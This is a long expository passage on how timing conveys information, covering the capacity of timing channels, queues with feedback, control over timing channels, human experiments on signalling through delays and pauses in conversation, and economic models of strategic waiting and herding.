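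One of their examples is a telephone that nobody answers. The caller dials, and after a random connection time the phone rings. The caller learns that it has rung, waits for a chosen length of time and dials again. The receiver hears only the rings, which are all alike. The gap between consecutive rings is the caller's wait plus the random connection time, and the receiver can't observe either separately.

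Suppose the connection time is exponentially distributed with a mean of one second. In a simple code, the sender might dial at once for no and wait three seconds before dialling for yes, with the receiver reading any gap longer than three seconds as yes. Connections take longer than three seconds 5 percent of the time, so the receiver misreads 5 percent of the noes. If both answers are equally common, the code sends one bit every 2.5 seconds on average, or 0.4 bits per second. Lengthening the wait to 6.9 seconds would reduce the misread noes to 0.1 percent, but the rate would fall to 0.22 bits per second.

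Better codes spread a message over a long series of gaps, so that the random connection times tend to average out. The timing capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can convey information through the times of otherwise identical events while making the chance of an error as small as desired. For exponentially distributed delays, Anantharam and Verdú proved that

timing capacity = 1 / (e × mean delay) nats per second

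Here e is about 2.718, and a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. With a mean delay of one second, the capacity is 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits, per second. A more precise clock would not raise the capacity, because the connection times limit it.

### Why the best pace is moderate

The formula follows from a trade-off between the number of rings and how much each ring conveys. The information in a gap is the receiver's uncertainty about its length minus the uncertainty that would remain if the receiver knew the caller's wait. Some would remain because the connection time is random, and the caller can't change that. The caller therefore wants the gaps to be as unpredictable as possible to someone who doesn't know the message.

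For a given average length, exponentially distributed gaps are the most unpredictable. Their entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is 1 + ln(g) nats if the average gap is g. The entropy of the connection time is 1 + ln(m) if its mean is m. Each ring can therefore carry at most

(1 + ln g) − (1 + ln m) = ln(g / m) nats

Since there are 1/g rings per second, the rate is ln(g / m) / g. For m = 1 second, this gives the following rates in bits.

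| Average gap between rings | Bits per ring | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 s | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 2 s | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.72 s | 1.44 | 0.53 |
| 4 s | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 s | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| 60 s | 5.91 | 0.10 |

If the caller dials almost immediately every time, the phone rings often, but the timing of the rings is nearly all noise. Very long waits make each ring informative, but a ring after an average gap of a minute carries less than twice as much information as one after ten seconds, and takes six times as long. The caller conveys the most information per second when the average gap is e times the mean delay. The caller then waits 1.72 seconds on average, and each ring carries exactly one nat.

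To reach this rate, the caller needs the right mix of waits. *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival and Modified Service Times*, by Ferrante, Quek and Win, describes the mix for a closely related problem. Applying it to the telephone, the caller dials at once after 37 percent of the rings and otherwise draws the wait from an exponential distribution with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The gaps between rings, each made up of a wait and a random connection time, are then exponentially distributed.

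Anantharam and Verdú showed that, among queues with the same average service time, one with exponential service times has the lowest capacity. At the other extreme, if every call took exactly one second to connect, the receiver could subtract that second and recover the caller's wait perfectly.

Partners who know only the average delay can still rely on the information rate possible with exponentially distributed delays. Sundaresan and Verdú (2000) proved in *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels* that a receiver who decodes as if the delays were exponential can achieve this rate with other delays of the same mean, provided that their statistical pattern stays the same over time.

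### Does it help to know when a signal arrived?

The caller always knew when the phone had rung, but a sender whose signals pass through a queue may not know when the receiver sees each one. Suppose a clerk handles forms one at a time and takes a random time over each. The sender chooses when to hand in a form, and the receiver sees only the time at which the clerk finishes it. If the clerk is still busy with the previous form, the new one waits, and the receiver can't tell exactly when it arrived.

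Information theorists say the sender has feedback when it can watch the clerk's output. Anantharam and Verdú found that feedback makes no difference to capacity if the time the clerk takes over each form is exponentially distributed. Aptel and Tchamkerten (2017), in *Bits Through Queues With Feedback*, showed that it increases capacity for some other distributions, for instance if every time between zero and one second is equally likely. Feedback can help because it lets the sender wait until the clerk is free and then choose exactly how long the clerk stays idle, whereas without it the sender can control the idle time only to within the time the clerk takes over a form.

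*Feedback Increases the Capacity of Queues with Bounded Service Times* (2023) extends this result to service times with an upper limit. However, Aptel and Tchamkerten proved that feedback gives no advantage with such times if the clerk always drops the current form to deal with the newest one.

### When the events also have content

Anantharam and Verdú also covered the usual case, in which partners can choose what to do as well as when to do it. At any pace, the total information rate is the timing rate plus the number of events per second times the information each event carries. The sender picks the pace with the highest total.

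Suppose again that the delay is exponential with a mean of one second, and that each event also carries one bit, such as a choice between two kinds of ring. A sender who ignored timing and sent events as fast as possible would approach 1 bit per second. The best combined rate is 1.06 bits per second, at an average gap of 1.36 seconds, so timing adds only 6 percent. If each event carries 1.44 bits or more, timing adds nothing, because the sender does best to send events as fast as possible, which leaves no room to vary the waits.

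When a sender can't speed up, any information the delay conveys is a gain. A Hanabi player, for example, gets one move per turn, however much there is to say. Timing is therefore most useful when partners have few opportunities to act or little choice about what to do, as in *The Mind*.

### Keeping a system stable with empty signals

The value of a timing signal also depends on how quickly the information goes out of date. In *Stabilizing a linear system using phone calls when time is information*, Khojasteh, Franceschetti and Ranade (2018) studied a controller that has to steer an unstable system but receives only rings without content. A sensor observes the system and times the rings, each of which arrives after a random delay.

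Picture a vehicle that drifts off its line, and drifts faster the further off it is. Without steering, its deviation grows exponentially:

deviation at time t = starting deviation × exp(at)

Any uncertainty about the deviation grows at the same rate. If *a* = 0.5 per second and the controller's estimate of the position is accurate to within 1 centimetre, then without new information it is accurate only to within 1.65 centimetres a second later, and to within about a metre and a half after ten seconds. To stop the uncertainty from growing, the controller needs enough information to shrink the range of possible positions by a factor of 1.65 every second, which is 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, per second. In general, the required rate is *a* nats per second, which is the system's entropy rate.

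Khojasteh and colleagues proved that the controller can bring the deviation to zero only if the timing capacity is at least as large as the entropy rate. This holds for any way of choosing when to ring and any way of steering. If the delays are exponential, they also proved the converse, that a capacity above the entropy rate is enough. With Anantharam and Verdú's formula, the condition becomes

1 / (e × mean delay) > a, or mean delay < 1 / (e × a)

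For a = 0.5, the vehicle can be kept on its line only if the mean delay is below about 0.74 seconds. A mean delay of 0.5 seconds gives a capacity of 0.74 nats per second, which is enough. A mean delay of 1 second gives only 0.37 nats per second, so no choice of ringing times will work.

The proof that a larger capacity suffices also shows how to use the rings. Nothing disturbs the vehicle after the start, so its later position depends only on where it started and how the controller has steered. The sensor therefore keeps describing the starting position in ever finer detail. After each batch of rings, the controller uses all the gaps so far to improve its estimate of the start, works out the vehicle's current position and steers against the deviation. This works because the estimate improves faster than the remaining error grows.

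If the rings arrived without any delay, the sensor could convey the exact starting position with a single ring, by ringing at a different time for each possible position.

The sensor also needs confirmation that each ring has arrived before it sends the next one. Khojasteh and colleagues suggest that the controller provide this by briefly shaking the system at an agreed frequency, which the sensor can detect.

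In simulations with 500 runs for each capacity, the share of runs that ended close to zero rose sharply once the capacity exceeded the entropy rate. The simulations illustrate the theorem more than they test a working code, because Khojasteh and colleagues assumed how often decoding would fail instead of decoding actual ring times.

The method fails if gusts of wind keep pushing the vehicle. Its starting state then no longer determines its position, so the sensor would also have to report each new disturbance. Khojasteh and colleagues do not resolve this case, or the case of systems that can drift in several ways at once.

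### Paying for information with reward

The sensor's only task was to inform the controller, but an agent that has another job may have to do that job less well in order to be informative. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Wu, Chen and Gündüz, 2025) studies this trade-off for an agent that earns rewards by acting, while a second agent watches how the environment changes and tries to read a message from those changes.

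In the games Wu and colleagues used, an agent that always takes the single best action in each situation conveys nothing, because it would act the same way whatever the message. To convey something, it must sometimes choose an action that earns less reward. The researchers proved that the highest possible information rate is a concave function of the minimum reward the agent must keep. If the agent gives up reward in equal steps, each step therefore adds no more information than the one before.

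They also trained neural networks to find practical codes. In a game called "Catch the Ball", the agent could average a reward of 1.66 if it ignored communication. When it accepted a reward of 1.5, it sent one bit every five moves without errors. If one bit in 10,000 could be wrong, it sent at the same rate with a reward of 1.6. When the researchers made the effects of its actions partly random, the agent could send less information with the same reliability.

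Wu and colleagues' agent chooses among actions at fixed time steps, but "wait" can be one of the actions, so the same reasoning applies to timing. In *The Mind*, players already use each wait to put the cards in order. Suppose Ana also wants to tell Ben whether her next card is close to the one she is playing. If the players need half a second to tell two plays apart, every card needs two possible play times, one for yes and one for no. The time per number doubles from half a second to a full second, so Ana holds a 20 for about 20 seconds instead of 10.

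## What partners must share for a delay to be understood

Eger and Gruss's Hanabi agents could understand each other's delays because both ran the same program. Two strangers can sometimes understand each other's timing too, even though they share no program and aren't allowed to discuss a code.

### Showing a partner where to move

Vesper, Schmitz and Knoblich (2016), in *Using Violations of Fitts' Law to Communicate during Joint Action*, seated 12 pairs of people at a table, with partners on opposite sides. Each person had a starting point and a row of three circular targets 20, 40 and 60 centimetres from it. One partner, the leader, saw on a screen which target was correct and moved a finger to it. The follower then tried to move to the matching target as fast as possible. The partners were not allowed to speak.

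One tone sounded when the leader's target appeared and another when the leader reached it. In the main condition, a cloth hid the leader and the tones were always the same, so the follower could learn about the target only from the time between them. There were two other conditions. In one, the pair could see each other, and in the other, the arrival tone had a different pitch for each target. Each pair completed 72 trials per condition, and after every trial the screen turned green for a match or red for a mismatch.

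People normally take longer to reach a more distant target of the same size, so a follower might have learned something even if the leader was not trying to help. Vesper and colleagues removed this cue by using Fitts' law, according to which movement time depends on an index of difficulty:

difficulty = log₂(2 × distance / width)

The targets were 1.6, 3.2 and 4.8 centimetres wide, with the widest farthest away, so all three had a difficulty of 4.64. A leader who moved naturally should have taken about the same time to reach each one.

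When followers had only the time between the tones, leaders moved at roughly the same speed to every target, so the farther ones took longer to reach. Vesper and colleagues measured how clear this signal was by dividing the average difference in time between neighbouring targets by the standard deviation of all the times. This ratio was 2.33, compared with 0.86 when the partners could see each other and 1.04 when the tones differed. Leaders made the times more distinct when followers needed them, so the timing was a signal and not just a cue.

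Leaders mostly changed how long they took to move, although waiting before moving would have sounded the same to the follower. The clarity of the movement time rose to 1.23, from 0.12 with vision and 0.28 with different tones, while the clarity of the starting time did not change significantly.

| What the follower could use | Matching targets |
|---|---|
| Sight of the leader | 94.1% |
| Tones of different pitch | 80.4% |
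| Only the time between two identical tones | 63.1% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

All but one of the pairs did better than chance with timing alone. In the pair that didn't, the leader's timing was very clear, but the follower never understood it.

A later paper from this research, *Modulating action duration to establish nonconventional communication* (2017), reports three experiments with the same overall result. Leaders changed how long their actions took when followers had no other way to get the information they needed, and clearer signals helped followers more. Leaders also preferred to separate the communicative part of an action from the practical part. Leaders in the 2016 experiment could have done this by pausing and then moving normally, but they didn't, so the preference may depend on what alternatives a task offers.

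### What the pairs had in common

The leaders and followers had no agreed code, but they shared a sense of time, a baseline against which to measure a delay, a view of the task, and the expectation that the leader was trying to help. We can see why each matters by imagining the experiment without it.

The follower has to hear the starting tone to judge the interval. But the partners' internal clocks don't have to agree exactly. The follower only has to sort intervals into short, medium and long, and someone who overestimates every interval by 20 percent can do this just as well. *The Mind* requires closer agreement, because players whose tempos differ can play cards with close numbers in the wrong order.

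Without a baseline, the follower could measure an interval but not tell whether it was long. If the first tone sounded at a random moment up to three seconds before the leader saw the target, the random wait would hide most of the differences between movement times. Even in the real experiment, a follower who hears a 1.2-second interval on the first trial has little to compare it with. Vesper and colleagues suggest that people may use their own motor system to predict how long a movement should take, and notice when it takes longer or shorter. Followers could also learn the leader's usual times over the 72 trials.

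A delay gets its meaning from the partners' shared understanding of the task. If the targets were all equally far away and differed only in colour, the follower could still tell a long interval from a short one, but would have no reason to connect either with red or blue. And if the follower thought the leader was not trying to help, they might take a long interval to mean only that the leader was tired.

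### Two natural readings of the same delay

Partners can see the same layout and still interpret a delay in opposite ways. Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues (2025), in *Joint action partners modulate the first step of an action sequence*, asked pairs to deliver a box on a computer screen in two steps. The sender slid the box to a point in the middle, and the receiver slid it on to a near or a far location. Only the sender knew which location was correct. The sender's slide always covered the same distance, so the sender could use its speed to inform the receiver without affecting where the box ended up.

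*Sensorimotor Communication in Joint Action*, Dockendorff's doctoral thesis (2024), describes the experiments in detail. In the first, with ten pairs, most senders moved faster for the far location and slower for the near one, and none did the reverse. A longer time therefore meant a nearer location, the opposite of its meaning in the experiment with the tones.

People usually take longer to reach distant things, but they also move faster towards them, so ordinary experience supports judging distance by either duration or speed. Suppose a slide normally takes one second and the sender does it in half a second. A receiver who judges by speed will choose the far location, while one who judges by duration will choose the near one.

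The rule people use seems to depend on what they can see. The followers who heard two tones knew only the duration, whereas Dockendorff's receivers watched the box move. In other experiments in the thesis, some observers saw the box slide, while others saw it jump from one place to another, which showed them the duration but not the speed. Those who saw it jump were more likely to think that longer meant farther.

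In *The Mind*, by contrast, the rules determine that a longer wait means a higher card. Players must play the lower card first, so a pair that waited longer for lower cards would lose. Strangers can therefore expect this relationship from the start and only have to find a common tempo through calibration.

### Expecting a partner to help

In the tone experiment, both partners were told that the follower could get information only from the leader's action. Dockendorff's pairs were asked only to work together to deliver as many boxes as possible to the correct location, so senders had to realise that they could help, and receivers had to realise that a change of speed might be an attempt to help.

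In the second experiment, 20 pairs completed 100 trials, swapping roles every 25. In 11 pairs, the first sender used clearly different delays for near and far within the first 25 trials. All but one of these pairs soon got nearly every delivery right. Most of the other nine stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

In half of the pairs, the receiver also learned after each trial whether the delivery had been correct. This made no significant difference. Feedback can help a receiver work out what a signal means, but it is little use if the sender isn't signalling. Six pairs never established communication. Half of the people in those pairs later said they had realised they were supposed to communicate, though Dockendorff warns that some may have realised it only when they read the question.

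An early attempt probably helped the partner too, because after the swap the new sender could copy a signal they had already seen. But the researchers did not choose which pairs tried early. People who thought of signalling at once may also have been more attentive or better at the task, so we can't tell how much of the later success was due to the early start.

### Codes that a stranger cannot guess

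A stranger would do much worse with Eger and Gruss's ten-message timing code. They might guess that the waits follow the order of the cards, but nothing in Hanabi suggests that short waits refer to playing a card and long ones to discarding one.

Without a rule for ordering them, ten messages could be matched to ten delays in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. If the messages were equally common and a stranger found out the correct meaning after each delay, the stranger would need to observe about 19 delays on average to learn nine of the meanings and infer the tenth by elimination. If the delays instead followed an order such as distance, one clear example would usually be enough to tell whether longer means farther or nearer.

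AI agents that train only with copies of themselves can develop arbitrary codes that nobody designed. Suppose an agent can use a short or long pause to tell its copy whether a card is safe to play. At first the pauses are random. If short pauses come slightly more often before safe cards, the copy scores a little higher by playing after a short pause. Training then strengthens both habits until a short pause always means "safe".

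In another training run, the opposite coincidence could make a short pause mean "unsafe". Both codes earn the full reward. Because each agent changes together with its copy, training does not favour a code that a stranger would expect.

If both codes are equally likely, agents from two separate runs will share a code half the time and misunderstand every message the other half. With ten messages and ten delays, two randomly chosen codes agree on one message on average, so the agents would do no better than guessing.

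The task can make some codes more likely than others. If waiting reduces the agents' reward, training should tend to assign short delays to common messages, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English. A stranger who knows which messages are common could then guess part of the code.

### How a receiver can tell that a delay is meant

A receiver has to notice that a delay might mean something before interpreting it. *Exploring the cognitive infrastructure of communication* (de Ruiter) studied this with what became known as the Tacit Communication Game. In the version analysed in *Recipient design in human communication* (Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2012), two players each have a token on a three-by-three grid. The sender sees where both tokens should end up, and has five seconds to move their own token to its goal while showing the receiver where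 the other token belongs. The receiver watches and then moves that token.

Senders most often marked the receiver's square by pausing on it. They also had to show which way the receiver's token should point, and many did this by moving back and forth between that square and a neighbouring one. On average, the 46 players got both the square and the direction right in 72 percent of trials.

According to de Ruiter, players convey their intentions through the parts of an action that are "dysfunctional" for its practical purpose. A sender who only wanted to reach their own goal would have no reason to stop on the way, so if the sender does stop, the receiver looks for another reason.

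We can put numbers on this inference. Suppose the token crosses four squares, each equally likely to be the receiver's goal. The sender pauses on the goal in 80 percent of cases, and on each of the other squares by accident in 5 percent. If the token pauses on only one square, the odds that this is the goal rather than any particular one of the others are

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.2) = 76 to 1

There are three other squares, so the posterior is 76/79, or 96 percent. If the sender pauses by accident on 30 percent of the other squares, the posterior falls to 76 percent. If the sender isn't trying to mark anything and is equally likely to pause on any square, the posterior stays at 25 percent.

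A sender's reaction to a mistake can also suggest that a pause was deliberate. Blokpoel and colleagues found that after a receiver chose the wrong square but the right direction, senders typically made their next pause about 12 percent longer, relative to the time they spent on other squares. Senders did not significantly change the pause after a mistake about direction alone, which a longer pause would not have corrected.

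There was also no significant change after receivers got both wrong. Blokpoel and colleagues argue from this that senders were thinking about why the receiver had gone wrong, instead of following a simple rule such as "wrong square, pause longer". This comparison is weak, because the pause still grew by about 7 percent on average and there were only about 40 cases of each kind. More persuasive evidence comes from where senders spent their time after receivers got both wrong. These receivers had often mistaken the neighbouring square for the goal, and senders then spent about 9 percent less time on that square.

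*Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (Buidze, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) removed pauses by showing the receiver the sender's path with every step lasting equally long. Senders used unexpected movements instead. The most common was to step into the receiver's square and back out, which succeeded 87 and 88 percent of the time in two groups of players. When senders just passed through the square, receivers found it 42 and 29 percent of the time. Senders used these methods in different proportions on easy and hard trials, so the success rates aren't perfectly comparable. But they fit the idea that a pause works because it departs from what the receiver expects, and that other departures can work too.

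How long a sender pauses can also depend on who they think is watching. In *Recipient design in tacit communication*, Newman-Norlund and colleagues told players that their partner was a child or an adult, though the same person played both roles. Players spent longer on the communicative parts of the game with the supposed child, but the difference shrank with experience.

Koch, Tyborowska and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating stereotypes and factual evidence in interpersonal communication*, found the same tendency in 95 seventeen-year-olds, who had to show a partner which of 13 places hid an acorn. They stayed on the right square 32 milliseconds longer when they thought the partner was a child, a difference probably too small for a partner to notice. They succeeded in 89.8 percent of trials, compared with 7.7 percent by chance. But they could signal with movements as well as pauses. The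 partner also worked for the researchers and was probably well practised, so two strangers might do worse.

### Silence before an answer

Pauses in conversation are harder to interpret. A person may hesitate because they are reluctant, are thinking or didn't hear the question, and the listener gets no clear signal when they guess right.

Speakers typically leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns, according to the review *Human turn-taking development*, so longer silences stand out. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* gives the example of a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday. After two seconds of silence, the caller answers his own question with "Probably not."

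His inference has some basis in how people speak. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015) cites a study by Kendrick and Torreira of replies to requests, offers and invitations in English. About 37 percent of all replies were refusals or similar unwelcome answers, but the share was about two-thirds among replies that took 700 milliseconds or more. By Bayes' rule, a silence that long is about 3.4 times as common before an unwelcome answer as before a welcome one. It is evidence of a refusal, but about a third of these slow replies were welcome.

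Bögels and colleagues tested whether listeners take the silence into account before they hear the answer. They took 120 requests, offers, proposals and invitations from Dutch telephone calls and added a "yes" or a "no" after either 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. They then recorded the brain activity of 32 listeners, looking for a response that is stronger when a word is less expected. After the short silence, "no" produced a stronger response than "yes". After the long one, the difference disappeared, so listeners apparently expected "yes" and "no" equally.

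People in different countries seem to take a delayed reply as a sign of reluctance. Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011), in *Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence*, played speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese altered telephone conversations in which the silence before the reply lasted 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. All three groups rated agreement or willingness lower after longer silences. But the average ratings differed between the groups, which suggests that listeners in different countries expect different amounts of agreement.

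The usual delay before a response also varies between languages. In a comparison of ten languages, average response times ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 468 in Danish, according to the review with the caller's example. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 750 milliseconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, though this comes from only 62 pairs and a different method. A silence that suggests a refusal in English may therefore be ordinary in Garrwa, and a listener who doesn't know the usual delay could mistake it for reluctance.

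Listeners can allow for another explanation for a delay if they know about it. In *Speech pause length predicts the attribution of willingness to help*, listeners thought native speakers were less willing to grant a request if they paused longer. They judged non-native speakers equally willing whatever the length of the pause, presumably because speaking a foreign language gives people another reason to be slow. This is sensible if the language caused the delay, but it means that a reluctant non-native speaker can't rely on a pause to convey reluctance.

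A silence can even have opposite meanings depending on how well the speakers know each other. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, studied gaps of more than two seconds. Strangers felt less connected at these moments, while friends felt more connected. Independent raters found only the strangers' gaps awkward, but they may have judged by more than timing, since the friends' gaps contained more genuine laughter.

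## When partners have a reason to wait or to hurry

Most of the people and agents described so far had nothing to gain by misleading anyone with their timing. Partners can gain by it when waiting leaves them worse off, or when one of them benefits from what the other fails to learn.

### Shared payoffs

Players of *The Mind* win or lose together. Suppose Ana and Ben already follow the best possible pair of rules for when to play. If Ana could do better by playing earlier than her card warrants, Ben would do better too, so their rules would not have been the best. The best rules are therefore an equilibrium, which means that nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. This is true whenever partners have identical payoffs, so nobody has a motive to fake a delay.

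Partners can still get stuck in a worse equilibrium, such as a needlessly slow tempo that neither can speed up alone without causing mistakes. In Hanabi, if neither player pays attention to the other's pauses, neither has a reason to time their own carefully, so the pauses stay uninformative.

### Two forecasters

Timing can also remain a reliable signal when agents care only about their own results. Gul and Lundholm (1995), in *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, studied agents who choose both an action and when to take it. In the two-agent case, each agent knows one number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each wants to forecast the sum of the two numbers accurately and soon. An agent with a higher number loses more by waiting.

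Suppose Ana's number is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.5. In equilibrium, players with higher numbers act earlier, so Ana moves first. Ben hasn't acted yet, so she knows his number is below 0.8. She expects it to be 0.4 on average and forecasts 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Ben infers from when she acted that her number is 0.8, and he immediately forecasts 1.3.

| | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
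| Neither can observe the other | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Each can see when the other acts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Ana does slightly worse here than she would have done alone, but only because Ben's number happens to be exactly average.

To see why neither would pretend to have a different number, we can fill in some costs. Let each agent lose the square of their forecasting error, plus 0.025 times their own number for every second that passes. The equilibrium wait is then

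wait = 10 × (1 − number) seconds

so Ana acts after 2 seconds, and Ben would have acted after 5.

At 2 seconds, Ana would lose 0.025 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.002 by waiting another tenth of a second. Ben would act in that time only if his number were between 0.79 and 0.80, and the chance of that is 1 in 80. If he did act, she would avoid an error of about 0.4, which is a loss of 0.16. Her expected gain from waiting is therefore 0.16 / 80 = 0.002, exactly what she would lose from the delay.

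An agent with the number 0.5 could expect the same gain from waiting at that moment but would lose only 0.00125, so they should keep waiting. An agent with 0.9 would lose 0.00225 and should already have acted. If everyone lost the same amount by waiting, each agent would do equally well acting at the time for any other number and would have no reason to keep to their own. If agents with low numbers lost more, they would act first.

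With these penalties, the first agent's average squared error is 0.042, half what it would be without timing, and the second agent makes no error. Including the penalty for waiting, an agent's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.052. If the agents had told each other the numbers at the start, the loss would have been zero.

### Similar forecasts without ignored information

Ben used his own number to make his forecast. If that number had been 0.3, he would have forecast 1.1. An outsider who saw forecasts of 1.2 and 1.3 in quick succession might still suspect that Ben had copied Ana, as people do in an information cascade. Gul and Lundholm argue that decisions can cluster in this way even when agents use their information efficiently.

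In a cascade, agents' choices between A and B stop revealing what they know. A forecast can take any value, so even a small difference in what an agent knows changes it.

The forecasts are also close together in time, because Ben has nothing left to wait for once Ana has acted. According to the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), this happens only with two agents. Gul and Lundholm found that agents in larger groups spread out their forecasts, except for the last two.

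### Waiting for someone else to go first

Agents reveal much less of what they know when they choose only whether to act. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, studied firms whose profits depend on the state of the economy and not on how many others invest. But investing reveals what a firm knows, so every firm would like to see what the others do before it invests.

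Ohio State University's lecture notes on *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* describe firms in a recession that may find an opportunity to invest. Finding one is itself a sign that demand has returned. We can work through a case with two firms and the following numbers:

- Demand has returned with a probability of 50 percent. If it has, each firm finds an opportunity with a probability of 70 percent, and otherwise with a probability of 30 percent.
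- Investing costs 60 and brings in 100 if demand has returned, or nothing if it hasn't.
- Waiting for one period reduces the value of any profit by 10 percent.

A firm with an opportunity is 70 percent sure that demand has returned, so it expects a profit of 10 from investing at once. If it knew that the other firm had an opportunity too, it would be 84 percent sure and expect a profit of 24.5. If it knew that the other firm had none, it would expect to lose 10.

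If the other firm always invests as soon as it can, waiting is better than investing at once. The other firm has an opportunity 58 percent of the time, so a firm that invests only after the other has invested earns 0.58 × 24.5 = 14.2 on average, or 12.8 after discounting for the delay. But if both firms wait, neither learns anything, and each would have done better to invest at once.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm with an opportunity invests immediately with 78 percent probability and otherwise waits. At that probability, investing and waiting are equally profitable, so each firm expects a profit of 10, the same as if it couldn't observe the other. According to the lecture notes, whenever firms in the model mix between investing and waiting, strategic delay cancels everything they could have gained by learning from each other.

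If neither firm invests in the first period, both become too pessimistic and give up. When both have an opportunity, this happens in about 5 percent of cases, although both could have expected a good profit.

Faster reactions make this worse. If waiting cost almost nothing, each firm would invest at once only about 70 percent of the time, and the firms would miss almost 9 percent of these shared opportunities. If waiting a period cost 30 percent of the profit, both would invest immediately. This agrees with Chamley and Gale's general results. When periods are very short, the game ends quickly and investment may collapse, but when they are longer, herding disappears. Beyond a certain point, adding more firms only increases the number that wait.

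In Çelen and Hyndman's *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, two participants had three stages in which to choose between a safe option and a risky one that they could not reverse. Participants delayed their choices to see what the other did.

### Who goes first?

The first to act may also reveal the outcome to others. Wagner (2018), in *Who goes first?*, gives the example of Werner Forssmann, a German physician who in 1929 pushed a thin tube through a vein in his arm into his heart. The technique had worked on animals decades earlier, but most people believed it would kill a human. Once Forssmann survived, everyone else could benefit from the experiment without taking the same risk.

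In Wagner's model, the first investor's return shows everyone whether the investment is good, which gives each agent a reason to let somebody else invest first. If the agents are about equally well informed, they grow more pessimistic and less likely to invest the longer nobody does. Overall they invest too little.

If some agents are much better informed than others, the poorly informed may invest first. A well-informed agent is sometimes very optimistic, and will then wait only if there is a good chance that someone else is about to invest. In equilibrium, the poorly informed agent creates that chance by investing at a higher rate. Its partner therefore learns more from its silence than it learns from its partner's, so it remains less informed and more likely to act. Wagner calls this "driving out" the well informed.

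The opposite order is possible too. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes a model by Zhang in which agents choose between two projects and differ in how accurate their information is. The best-informed agent moves first because it has the least to learn from the others, who then immediately copy its choice. In this model, how long an agent waits reveals how accurate its information is, but not which project it favours.

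An observer who doesn't know which of these situations applies can't tell whether a prompt move comes from the agent who knows most or the one who knows least.

### Fast and unreliable, or slow and accurate

The same group may be able to settle into either a hasty or a patient pattern. In their presentation *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing*, Hauser, Murto and Välimäki (2023) consider a large group whose members each have one private clue about whether the state of the world is L or R. Each person may guess at any time but cannot change the guess, everyone sees all guesses, and a correct guess is worth more the earlier it comes.

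The group can't learn a lot quickly. If early guesses revealed a great deal, everyone would wait for them and no one would guess early. Hauser and colleagues conclude that information must come either slowly or imprecisely, and describe an equilibrium of each kind.

In the "rush" equilibrium, someone with one of the strongest clues guesses first and everybody else immediately copies the guess. In the informative equilibrium, people with the strongest clues guess one at a time, at random moments, while the others wait. Each guess sets off a burst of further guesses, after which the group is either certain of the answer or as uncertain as before. Eventually almost everyone guesses correctly.

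Their formula for two equally likely states illustrates the difference. Suppose the people with the strongest clues are 70 percent sure, and a correct guess loses value at a rate of 1 percent per second. In a rush, everyone copies a guess that is right 70 percent of the time. In the informative equilibrium, the group finds out the answer after 13 seconds on average, and those who waited receive about 89 percent of the full value. The people with the strongest clues gain nothing from the slower equilibrium, because the disadvantage of going first falls on them.

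Slow learning can also produce accurate beliefs too late. Murto and Välimäki (2013), in *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information*, studied firms that must decide when to invest, not whether to. In the most informative equilibrium, each firm acts as if its signal favours investing early more than the signal of any other firm still waiting. The first firm to invest has to worry about why nobody else has done so yet. In very large groups, the firms together learn the right time to invest, but almost all of them learn it too late. They still do better on average than they would alone.

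### When the first mover wants company

The firms in these models had no reason to care whether others followed them. An agent who benefits from being followed has more reason to act early.

In *The effect of endogenous timing on coordination under asymmetric information*, Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman (2014) studied two players who each decide whether and when to invest. Investing is more attractive if the economy is good and if the other player invests too. In equilibrium, a player who is optimistic enough invests immediately, which may persuade a partner to invest who otherwise would not have.

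An early investment helps the partner in two ways. Suppose Ana and Ben are each thinking of opening a stall on the same street. A stall costs 50 and brings in 100, but only if the street is busy and both of them open. Ben gives the street a 60 percent chance of being busy and, independently, Ana a 70 percent chance of opening. He therefore expects a stall to bring in 42, which is less than it costs.

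If Ana opens first, Ben no longer has to worry about being alone, so he expects 60. Brindisi and colleagues call this the complementarity effect. Her promptness also suggests she has good information about the street. If this raises his estimate of a busy street to 75 percent, he expects 75. They call this the learning effect.

In their experiments, learning affected participants' behaviour more than complementarity did, and participants earned significantly more when they could choose their timing. An earlier version of the paper, from 2011, reports that the theory also predicts an improvement over a game in which both players decide at the same moment.

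People may also hurry because they fear being overtaken. Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008) tested games in which each player's clock starts when they receive a signal at a random moment, and waiting is profitable until somebody else moves. As their theory predicted, players waited less when their clocks were more closely synchronised, and when moves were visible, the others followed as soon as the first player moved.

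### Hiding a hesitation

Agents can have directly opposed interests in what a delay reveals. Yoon's *Endogenous Timing of Actions under Conflict* describes two competitors who both wait, the less-informed one to learn from the other and the better-informed one to avoid revealing what it knows.

When two people haggle, the one whose response time reveals information may want to respond faster instead. Suppose a seller asks for $30. A buyer who values the item at $35 can easily say no, but one who values it at $50 must turn down a $20 gain in the hope of a better offer. The drift diffusion model predicts that the second buyer will take longer. A seller who notices the hesitation can keep the next price high, so this buyer has a reason to refuse quickly.

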